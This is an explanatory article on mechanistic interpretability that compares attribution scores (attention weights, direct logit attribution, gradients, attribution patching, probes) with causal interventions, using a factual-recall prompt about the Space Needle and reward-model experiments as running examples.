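# Attribution, Intervention and Claims of Storage in Neural Network Interpretability

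## What it means to say that part of a network carries, causes or stores a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs. Networks learn their parameters from data and nobody designs the steps they carry out, so researchers try to work out what each part does after training. They often make claims about a single part, such as that an attention head causes the model to name the right city, or that a layer stores a fact about a landmark. Such a claim may rest on an attribution score, a number representing the part's share of the output, calculated without altering the run. It may also rest on an intervention, in which the researcher sets the part to another value and lets the rest of the computation continue. What the claim can mean depends a good deal on which method the researcher used.

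The running example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a competent language model continues with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a nearly identical prompt in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to investigate where GPT-style models store facts.

### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token position it predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total at a position is the residual stream. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the stream at position $t$ after layer $l$ is

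$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m$ the output of its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward layer").

Information moves between positions only through attention. An MLP block works on one position at a time. An attention block consists of several heads, each of which computes a weighted mixture of information from the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the stream at the current position. At the last word of the prompt, "of", the stream initially contains no information about the Space Needle, so at least one head has to bring some over from the earlier words before the model can answer "Seattle".

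At that last position, the model rescales the final stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often track a logit difference, here the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer such as "Paris", which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Unlike the logit of "Seattle" alone, the difference leaves out increases that the two answers share. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, describes "relation heads", which respond to the relation in a prompt ("in the city of") and raise the logits of many answers of the right kind, largely regardless of the subject. Such a head raises the logits of both "Seattle" and "Paris". Most of that increase cancels in the difference, and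 what remains depends more on this particular landmark.

Weights are the numbers in the model's matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the values that those weights produce on one input. The residual stream for the Space Needle prompt exists only for that run, and a prompt about the Colosseum produces a new one. Overwriting an activation therefore changes a single run, while changing a weight can alter every run that uses it. Meng and colleagues first intervened on activations to trace where information flows, and then, in separate experiments, on weights.

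"Component" here means any part of the network that a researcher chooses to score or alter, from a whole layer down to one neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) argues that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers, since single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. A head that helps in the Seattle example may therefore have other functions too.

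### Three claims about one component

A researcher might claim that information about Seattle passes through the MLP block of some middle layer at the position of "Needle". A bolder claim is that changing the block's output changes the model's answer, and a still bolder one is that its weights store the fact. None of these claims implies the next, though it is easy to infer the last from the first.

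To test whether the information passes through, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the city off the block's output. If the probe succeeds, an outside classifier can recover the information, but the model itself may not use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt a proposal by Harding that sets three stricter conditions for calling a pattern of activations a representation of some property. The activations must correlate with the property, which a probe can show. The model must also use the information, so that removing it makes the model do worse at its task. Finally, it must be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property. For example, if a researcher copies in the activation from a run about the Eiffel Tower, the model should become predictably more likely to answer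 "Paris".

A component can add to the right answer and still fail that kind of test. Relation heads raise the logit of the correct city, so a tally of contributions counts them as helpful. But when *Summing Up the Facts* patched the top few relation heads, replacing their activations with ones from other runs, performance did not fall on average. The paper takes this as a sign that the heads do not meaningfully depend on the subject. That seems right, and it means that these heads help explain why the model names a city, but not why it picks Seattle over Paris.

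The step from "causes" to "stores" is harder to justify. All three criteria above concern activations, so a block could meet them all while the fact was stored in the weights of another layer. For example, a head might copy whatever city information has gathered at "Needle" to the end of the prompt. Removing that head would ruin the answer, but the same head might also copy Rome for the Colosseum, with nothing about either city in its weights.

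In real models, a component that moves information may also store it, so identifying a component as an attention head does not settle what its weights contain. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes fact recall as a sequence. Early MLP blocks enrich the vector at the subject's last token until it encodes many of the subject's attributes. Information about the relation then reaches the final position, and attention heads extract the requested attribute. The same paper found that these heads often encode mappings from subjects to attributes in their own parameters, so they do more than fetch facts held in the MLP blocks.

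### Direct and total effects

Even the claim that a component causes a behaviour is ambiguous, because it can refer to a total or a direct effect. When a researcher changes one component, every later component that reads from it receives a different input and may change too. The total effect includes these later changes. To measure the direct effect, the researcher holds the other components at their values from the unaltered run and counts only the change that travels straight along the residual stream to the logits.

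Causal inference has a notation for this. The expression $do(Z = z')$ means that the experimenter sets the variable $Z$ to $z'$ by force, whatever value its inputs would have given it. Write $u$ for the prompt, $Y$ for the output measure (say, the logit difference), $z$ for the component's normal value and $M$ for all the other components, with $m(u)$ for the values they take on the unaltered prompt. Then, following McGrath and colleagues,

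$$TE = Y(u \mid do(Z = z')) - Y(u \mid do(Z = z))$$

$$DE = Y(u \mid do(Z = z',\, M = m(u))) - Y(u \mid do(Z = z))$$

They also define an indirect effect, in which the component keeps its normal value while the other components take the values they would have if it were ablated (its normal output removed).

The direct and total effects can differ widely without either being wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose the logit for "Seattle" exceeds the logit for "Paris" by 4.0. If a researcher zeroes a late attention block at the last position and freezes everything after it, the difference falls to 2.5. If the later layers are free to respond, it falls only to 3.5, because one of them now adds more to the difference. The direct effect is −1.5 and the total effect is −0.5.

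McGrath and colleagues found gaps of this sort in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, on factual prompts. They had expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as its direct contribution implied, since ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it did less damage. But early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. The model is old, but the definitions do not depend on it, and the results show that rankings by direct and total effect can disagree about which layers matter.

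The block at "Needle" adds its output to the residual stream at that position, but the model computes its prediction from the stream at "of". The output can reach that position only through an attention head in a later layer. The block's direct effect on the answer is therefore exactly zero, however much the answer depends on it, and a method that measures direct contributions will never find it. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject and then restores single activations, and found that middle-layer MLP blocks at the last subject token were important.

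Papers define "total effect" differently. Meng and colleagues use it for the drop in the probability of the right answer when they corrupt the subject of the prompt, and they call their measure for an individual component the "indirect effect". Below, a component's total effect is the change in output from altering that component.

### The causal ladder

A claim needs a stated quantity behind it, which statisticians call the estimand. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, defines it as whatever quantity would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. "Does this block matter for Seattle?" has no estimand. A version that specifies one, so that a second laboratory could try to measure the same thing, is "By how much does the logit difference between the right city and a wrong one change, on average over these 200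 landmark prompts, when we replace the block's output at the last subject token with its output from a prompt about a different landmark?"

Estimands are usually classified using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its lowest level is association (does A go together with B?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the highest is the counterfactual (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Here $h$ is the model's internal representation at some layer, and $y$ is whether the model refuses.

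| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does $h$ predict refusal, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Does $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ differ from the baseline $p(y)$? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the result holds for new jailbreaks |
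| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model's refusal, which $\tilde{h}$ would have made it refuse? | On this run, that change would have caused refusal | The same holds for other inputs |

The association result does not show that $h$ plays a part in the refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both. An intervention rules this out because the experimenter, rather than an earlier layer, sets the value of $h$. It does not rule out a second route through the network that would also have produced the refusal. The measured effect is also an average over only the prompts tested.

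It is less clear whether interpretability researchers can reach the counterfactual level. Joshi and colleagues take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have produced if its layer-5 activation had been the one from "The Colosseum is in". They say that rerunning the prompt with that activation swapped in is only the second of three steps needed to answer this. The researcher must first infer the unobserved factors that explain this particular run, then swap the activation, and then work out the result with those factors held fixed. The first and last steps need a structural model, an explicit account of how the variables depend on one another, and in their view standard patching lacks one.

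McGrath and colleagues offer a fair reply to this by treating the network itself as the structural model. Researchers know its every parameter, and only the prompt comes from outside. On this view, there is nothing left to infer, and the rerun does show what that swap would have done on that prompt. The disagreement probably depends on what the variable is. The rerun looks sufficient if the variable is a particular vector of activations. It is not sufficient for a concept, as in "had the model not been thinking of Paris", because swapping a whole vector changes many things at once and nobody has shown which of them is the concept. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching and true counterfactuals coincide in transformers.

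The causal ladder has no separate level for claims about storage. The *do* notation extends to weights, so an experimenter who edits a weight and sees a new answer has interventional evidence that the edit changed the answer. It is a further claim that the weight stored the old answer before the edit.

### Where the language of storage came from

Much of the talk of storage goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. An MLP block consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function $f$ between them. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an input vector $x$ is

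$$FF(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top) \cdot V$$

They proposed reading each row of $K$ as a key and the matching row of $V$ as a value. The input's product with a key, passed through $f$, gives a coefficient for how well the input matches that key. The block outputs the sum of the values, each weighted by its coefficient. On this reading, a key might match mentions of the Space Needle, and its value might push towards "Seattle".

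The evidence came from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students looked at the 25 training passages that most strongly matched each of 160 sampled keys, and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In lower layers the pattern was often just a shared last word, while in upper layers it was more often a topic. The link between keys and values was much weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the next word in the key's best-matching passage. In the lower ten layers it almost never was. Above them the rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times better than chance (0.0004%) but far below what a lookup table would give. Each layer's output also combined many of these memories. A typical input activated hundreds of them per layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top token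 was not the top token of any single memory.

Nearly all of this evidence is associational. The experimenters deleted words from the input and measured how the coefficients changed, but they did not switch off a memory to see whether the model could no longer give an answer. The formula also holds for any MLP block of this shape, including an untrained one with random weights. "Key-value memory" is therefore a fair description of the block's arithmetic, but it does not establish that a particular value holds a particular fact.

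Later papers still adopted the vocabulary. Meng and colleagues cite the key-value reading in discussing how facts are "stored in weights", but they treat the second matrix as one associative memory instead of analysing each neuron separately. They tested the idea with a weight edit called ROME. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula and offers knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of it. Sparse autoencoders are a newer tool that learns a large dictionary of features from a model's activations. A unit is interpretable in this sense if people can describe what activates it, but that is far from showing that the model would stop producing "Seattle" without the unit.

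## Computing attribution scores, and what each one measures

Depending on the formula used, an attribution score may be a share of a sum, a slope, or an estimate of what an experiment would show. Researchers devised most of these formulas to score inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, and later applied them to components inside the network. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the input methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and argue that all of them rely on assumptions. For example, a method may need a reference value to represent the absence of a feature, and changing that value can change the score.

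### Attention weights

The simplest score to obtain is an attention weight. An attention head at position $t$ compares a query vector $q_t$ with a key vector $k_s$ from every position $s$ up to $t$, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. It uses the weights to average the value vectors $v_s$, and a matrix $W_O$ turns the average into the head's output. (These keys and values are separate from the ones in the key-value reading of MLP blocks.) With $d$ for the length of the query vector,

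$$A_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_O v_s$$

The forward pass already computes the attention weights, so reading them takes no extra computation. A weight of 0.7 from "of" to "Needle" means that this head multiplies the value vector at "Needle" by 0.7 before adding it to the others. The weight doesn't measure that vector's size or direction, so a position with a weight of 0.1 can add more to the logit of "Seattle" than one with 0.7. A weight on the position of "Needle" also differs from a weight on the word itself, because by the middle layers the vector at that position contains information from earlier words too.

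In 2019 researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers and question-answering models that combined a recurrent network, an older design, with a single attention layer. The learned weights generally correlated only weakly with gradient-based scores and with the effect of deleting words. Jain and Wallace could also often shuffle the weights, or substitute very different ones, without changing the prediction much.

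Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that weights constructed separately for each example are not a model that anyone could have trained, and that finding a second possible explanation does not refute the first. They trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. When they gave a simpler model these weights, held fixed, it performed worse than with the original weights. On some datasets, uniform weights did about as well as learned ones, so those datasets could not settle the question.

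Much of this dispute was about what "explanation" should mean, and neither side studied transformers with many layers of heads. The weights describe the mixture accurately, but they don't show whether the answer depends on it. Jain and Wallace were right to test that by changing the weights, even if their particular changes were open to objection.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution takes account of what attention weights leave out, the size and direction of what a component writes. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, sets out the arithmetic for reward models, which developers use to train language models and which give each response a single quality score $r$. The last step multiplies the final residual stream by a weight vector $w_r$ and adds a constant:

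$$r = w_r^\top h_{\text{final}} + b_r$$

The final stream is itself a sum of the initial token vector and everything that the $L$ layers have added to it:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\text{attn}^{(l)} + \text{mlp}^{(l)}\right)$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives one term for each block:

$$r = w_r^\top h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(w_r^\top \text{attn}^{(l)} + w_r^\top \text{mlp}^{(l)}\right) + b_r$$

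Each term is one block's score, and the terms add up exactly to the output. For a language model, the researcher replaces $w_r$ with the unembedding vector for "Seattle" minus the one for "Paris", and the terms add up to the logit difference. Heads can have separate scores too, since an attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. The calculation takes one forward pass, plus one dot product per component.

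A direct attribution score measures how far a component's own output points along the direction that the model reads at the end. It excludes the component's effects through other components, which can be large, as a toy network with two components shows. The early component, E, writes 1 on a direction that the model does not read at the end. The later component, A, reads that direction, doubles the value and writes the result on the output direction, so the output is 2. Direct attribution gives E a score of 0 and A a score of 2, which correctly sum to the output. But if a researcher removes E, A reads 0 and writes 0, and the output falls to 0. Removing E therefore lowers the output as much as removing A, although direct attribution ranks E last.

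The sum is exact only if the divisor in the final normalisation is treated as a constant. Most transformers divide the final stream by a measure of its size before reading it, and that size depends on all the components together. Researchers usually take the divisor from the actual run and hold it fixed, and Nadaf likewise absorbs the normalisation into $w_r$. This can hide a component's effect on the divisor. Suppose component X writes 3 on the output direction and component Y writes 4 at right angles to it. The stream then has length 5, and dividing by that length gives an output of 3/5, or 0.6. Y's score is 0, but without Y the length would be 3 and the output would be 1, so Y lowers the output by 0.4.

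### Gradients and integrated gradients

To give E its due, a score has to follow E's influence through A. A gradient does this. It is the rate at which the output measure $M$ changes as a component's activation $a$ changes, with all later components free to respond. Backpropagation, the procedure that developers use to train networks, computes it for every component in one backward pass. To turn the rate into a score, the researcher multiplies it by a chosen change in the activation, from $a$ to $a'$:

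$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

With $a' = 0$, this is the negative of the activation times the gradient, and it estimates the effect of removing the component. In the toy network, A doubles what E writes, so the output changes by 2 for each unit E writes. The estimate for removing E is therefore −2, which is correct, and the estimate for removing A is also −2.

The estimate is exact here because the toy network is linear. In general, the formula gives the change that would follow if the output carried on in a straight line at its present slope. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-variable function to show how this fails:

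$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so $f$ rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and is flat afterwards. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 changes $f$ from 0 to 1. A researcher who multiplies the gradient by the distance of 2 predicts a change of 2 from the slope of 1 at $x = 0$, or a change of 0 from the slope of 0 at $x = 2$. Both estimates are wrong, but the estimate of 0 is more worrying in practice because a researcher who relies on it will miss a component that has pushed the output as far as it will go.

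Sundararajan and colleagues proposed averaging the slope over the whole path. For an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a network function $F$, the integrated gradient of feature $i$ is

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

On the path from 0 to 2, the slope of $f$ is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer, 1. With several features, the scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. A computer has to approximate the integral by adding up gradients at separate points, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

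The meaning of a score depends partly on the baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a black image for vision models and a vector of zeros in place of the word embeddings for text. With a zero vector as the baseline, a score for "Needle" reflects the difference between having that word and having no word. If the baseline is a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the score reflects the difference between the Eiffel Tower and the Space Needle, which is closer to what someone studying this fact would want to know.

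### Attribution patching and its relatives

Attribution patching uses two prompts to supply the change in activation. Let $x$ be the clean prompt about the Space Needle, and $x'$ a corrupted prompt that names the Eiffel Tower. In the version that Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, write down, the score of component $c$ is

$$\hat e_c = \left(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\right)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

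summed over token positions, where $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer. This is the earlier gradient formula with a particular experiment in mind. It estimates how $L$ would change under activation patching, that is, if a researcher copied the corrupted activation into the clean run and let the later layers respond. A large negative score means that the patch should hurt the answer. Other papers subtract the other way round and take the gradient on the corrupted run, so a reader has to check both before comparing scores. The example function shows that more than the sign is at stake: with 2 as the clean value and 0 as the corrupted one, the gradient on the clean run gives an estimate of 0 and the gradient on the corrupted run gives 2.

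Attribution patching is attractive because it takes much less compute than activation patching, which needs a separate forward pass for each component. Even the five models that Li and Subramani compare, which have at most 4 billion parameters, each have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Attribution patching scores all of a model's components from two forward passes and one backward pass. Direct attribution is also fast. Nadaf timed it at about 10 seconds per pair of responses on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, against about 30 minutes to patch all 64 of the model's attention and MLP blocks. Some of that gap probably comes from his code, since 64 forward passes of a model this size should not take half an hour on the data-centre GPU he used.

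Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work out what the shortcut leaves out. Write $\delta$ for the change in activation and $\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$ for the true effect of the patch. The error is then

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes, and $\Phi$ collects the higher-order terms. Most of this curvature comes from the rest of the network and little from the component itself. Across three model families the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). A correction that looks only at the component's own nonlinearity will therefore miss most of the error.

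They turn the first error term into a reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A value of $\tilde R$ near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, while a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the error term to the estimate also corrects it, but this takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. Since that is too much compute to use on every component, they recommend correcting only those with a high $\tilde R$.

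This score can also miss an error. In the example function, the second derivative at $x = 0$ is 0, so $\tilde R$ is 0, even though the estimate is 2 and the true change is 1. Zhang and Wang rule this case out by assuming that the output varies smoothly along the path, as it does with the nonlinear functions GELU and SiLU. But a smooth function can still bend sharply at some distance from where the researcher measures it. Zhang and Wang checked their bound on the higher-order terms by measuring the curvature at three points on each path, and it held for 82% of component and prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. For large changes, they split the patch into smaller steps and correct each one.

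EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) instead averages gradients at several points between the two prompts. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and let $g_k$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_c$ when the model runs on the embeddings $z' + (k/m)(z - z')$. Li and Subramani multiply the change in activation by the average of $m$ such gradients:

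$$\hat e_c^{\,IG} = \left(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\right)^\top \frac{g_0 + g_1 + \dots + g_{m-1}}{m}$$

They use $m = 5$. Five such points on the path from 0 to 2 in the example function have slopes of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gives an estimate of 1.2, much closer to the correct value of 1 than 0 or 2. EAP-IG also lacks the exact guarantee of ordinary integrated gradients. It multiplies the average gradient by the activation's overall change, which assumes that the activation moves in a straight line. The embeddings do, but the activation of a component in layer 12 generally does not. The intermediate embeddings also match no real text, so some of the gradients come from inputs unlike any in training.

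Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the product but alters the gradient:

$$\hat e_c^{\,RelP} = \left(a_c(x) - a_c(x')\right)^\top \frac{\partial L_{\text{rep}}(x')}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $L_{\text{rep}}$ has the same value as $L$, but the backward pass follows different rules. For example, it treats attention weights and normalisation scales as constants and halves the gradient through certain products in the MLP blocks. These rules are meant to give a better estimate of the effect of patching from a single backward pass. But because the attention weights are held constant, the gradient omits any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends. In the Seattle example, a component that made a later head attend to "Needle" would get no credit for doing so.

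The two methods can give very different results. When Li and Subramani scored the same components on the same examples with EAP-IG and RelP, the average rank correlation was only 0.36. They also collected the components that recurred in the top 10% across examples of a task, and measured the overlap between two such sets as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. The EAP-IG and RelP sets for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG sets for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the set more than changing the task did. Scores for input features also vary by method. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5.

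### Probes and decodability

A probe's score is its accuracy. The researcher records an activation $h$ on many landmark prompts, labels each with its city, fits a classifier such as

$$\hat y = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

and tests it on prompts kept out of the fitting. High accuracy shows only that the city is decodable from $h$. Fitting a probe is cheap, but the choice of test prompts matters. If the same landmarks appear in both sets, the probe can learn that whatever vector marks "Space Needle" goes with Seattle. It will then succeed even in a layer where the model has only registered the words, because the probe has learned the fact from the labels. Keeping whole landmarks out of the fitting closes this shortcut.

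The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the model's own unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. Nadaf's counterpart for reward models is $w_r^\top h^{(l)} + b_r$. The difference between the readings before and after a layer equals the sum of that layer's direct attributions, so the lens misses whatever direct attribution misses. In the toy network, it would give 0 after E and 2 after A.

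### Between description and cause

Nadaf's software returns contributions and patching results as different types of object, because researchers so often report a contribution as if it were a cause. Separating descriptive scores from causal ones in this way is a good safeguard, but some direct attribution and gradient scores are also causal effects if one holds the right things fixed.

Take direct logit attribution. Suppose a researcher measures the direct effect of replacing a component's output $z$ at the last position with zero, and freezes the normalisation scale as well. The output changes from $w_r^\top h_{\text{final}} + b_r$ to $w_r^\top (h_{\text{final}} - z) + b_r$, so

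$$DE = -\,w_r^\top z$$

This is the attribution score with its sign reversed, so direct attribution gives the exact result of one intervention, replacing the component's output with zero. Replacing the output with its average $\bar z$ would give $w_r^\top(\bar z - z)$ instead. A component that writes the same large vector on every prompt can have a high score when the replacement is zero, but it always scores zero when the replacement is the average.

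Gradient scores are closer still to interventions. Sarpong and Commey describe all gradient-based methods as associational unless one makes assumptions about how the data were generated. That is reasonable for a loan model, where changing an applicant's income in the world would also change other features. It fits less well inside a network, where the researcher has the whole mechanism and can set any activation directly. A gradient there is the effect of a very small intervention divided by its size. Extrapolating from that to the effect of replacing a whole activation is doubtful. Attribution patching gives the exact total effect if the output is linear between the original and replacement activations. Integrated gradients also give it when only one component moves from $a$ to $a'$ and everything later responds, though a single patched forward pass would produce the same number with less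 computation.

Whether the scores add up to the output has little bearing on any of this. In the toy network, direct attribution gives 0 + 2 = 2, which matches the output. Removing either E or A alone lowers the output by 2, so the two removal effects add up to 4. Both effects are correct, and their sum exceeds the output because the same 2 units depend on both E and A. A method whose scores must add up to the output has to divide those units between E and A, so it cannot also report the full effect of each removal.

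The same thing happens when neither component works through the other. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assign the whole change to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path. Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be switched on, assign 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective". Both sets of scores add up to 1, but setting either variable back to 0 lowers the output by 1, so the two drops add up to 2. When components can substitute for each other, the drops add up to less than the output. For example, if the output is 1 whenever at least one of two components is active, and both are active, removing either alone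 leaves the output unchanged.

### Tests and limits of attribution methods

A plausible-looking score may depend very little on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in methods that highlight the important pixels of an image. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, in all layers at once, in one layer after another, or in a single layer, and compared the highlighted pixels before and after. They reasoned that what a model has learned is in its weights, so a method that is insensitive to the weights cannot help anyone debug the model. A second test compared a model trained on the real labels with one trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some methods, such as guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, were independent of both the weights and the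 training data, although they had done well on other measures of quality.

These tests are still useful for rejecting a method, but passing them is only weak evidence in its favor. Direct logit attribution responds to changes in the weights, so it would pass the first test, but it still gives E a score of 0. Its terms also add up exactly in a network with random weights, so a correct sum doesn't show that the researcher has found anything the model learned.

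*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; final version 2024) proves a more general limit. It covers methods that are both complete and linear, where linear means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. For any moderately rich class of models, which easily includes neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem concerns what one can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey summarise it differently, as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients do satisfy both of the theorem's conditions.

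Three functions of one variable give the idea. Each goes from 0 at a baseline of $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x), \qquad g(x) = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad h(x) = 2.5x - x^2$$

Any complete method gives $x$ a score of 1 in all three cases. But a small increase in $x$ from 2 leaves $f$ unchanged, raises $g$ and lowers $h$. The score correctly describes the change from the baseline, but it can't be used to predict how the function behaves near $x = 2$. Agreement between complete methods is therefore little reassurance. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual requirements, including completeness, tend to produce similar attributions, so two methods that share them may agree for that reason alone.

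Later work found similar limits under other assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers an outsider who knows only what class of functions a model belongs to, and who sees the model's prediction for one input and then an explanation of it. The explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could still be, where complexity is roughly how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Gradients are uninformative in this sense if the model could be any differentiable function. They become informative if the outsider also knows that the model's gradients and curvature are low, or that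 the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

This is a serious problem for a regulator or customer who receives only an explanation. Günther and colleagues have such cases in mind, and doubt that current methods would be appropriate under the EU's AI Act. An interpretability researcher with access to the weights is better placed, because they can use a score to choose which components to examine and then alter those components to see what happens. The theorems give researchers a reason not to infer behaviour from the score alone, but don't establish how often a score that takes little compute picks the right components in real models.

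*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) avoids the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues by using only the order of its scores, so completeness, the requirement that scores add up, does not apply. The method learns a score for each component through training. Each training step draws a random number $k$, leaves roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components at their normal activations and blends the rest towards their activations on a different prompt. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Arora and colleagues note that Bilodeau and colleagues recommended optimising directly for the task at hand. The method is closely related to older ones: after a single step of simple training, the scores equal, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Full training takes far more computation than one backward pass, with 5,000 steps in some of their experiments.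 A high score means that a component belongs to a small set that together preserves the answer. If two members of that set can substitute for each other, removing one may still leave the answer unchanged.

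## How far attribution scores agree with interventions

Researchers can test how well a score predicts an intervention by scoring a set of components, intervening on the same components and comparing the two lists. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists put the components in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Published values range from −0.45 to 0.97. Much of that spread comes from differences in how well the two measurements match. If they track different outputs, cover different token positions or assume different replacement values, a low correlation is only partly due to the score.

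### Direct attribution in reward models

The most discouraging results come from Nadaf, who compared direct attribution with activation patching in two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. He treated each attention block and each MLP block in a model's 32 layers as one component, giving 64 per model. For a prompt with a preferred and a dispreferred response, he ranked the blocks by the size of their direct attribution. He then copied each block's activations from the dispreferred response into the run on the preferred one, and ranked the blocks again by how much the reward changed. The mean rank correlation was −0.256 on Skywork and −0.027 on ArmoRM. Of the six correlations behind these means, three were negative with p-values below 0.05, and the highest was 0.125.

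Attribution and patching rank blocks at opposite ends of the network highest. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the top three blocks by attribution were the last three MLP blocks, in layers 31, 30 and 29, with scores of 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 reward units. The top three by patching were the MLP blocks in layers 0 and 1 and the attention block in layer 0, with effects of 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09. Patching the late MLP blocks had almost no effect.

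Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, arguing that other paths can compensate for a late block but not for an early one. That can't be right for the highest-scoring block, the MLP block in layer 31, because only the final normalisation and the reward head come after it, and neither could have compensated for it. Perhaps the block adds about the same amount to the reward of both responses, so swapping its activations changes little. Or the patch may have missed the last token, which is the only position the attribution scores cover and the one from which the model computes the reward. The patches start at the first token and stop where the shorter response ends, so if the preferred response was longer, its last token kept its original activation and patching the last block could not have changed the reward.

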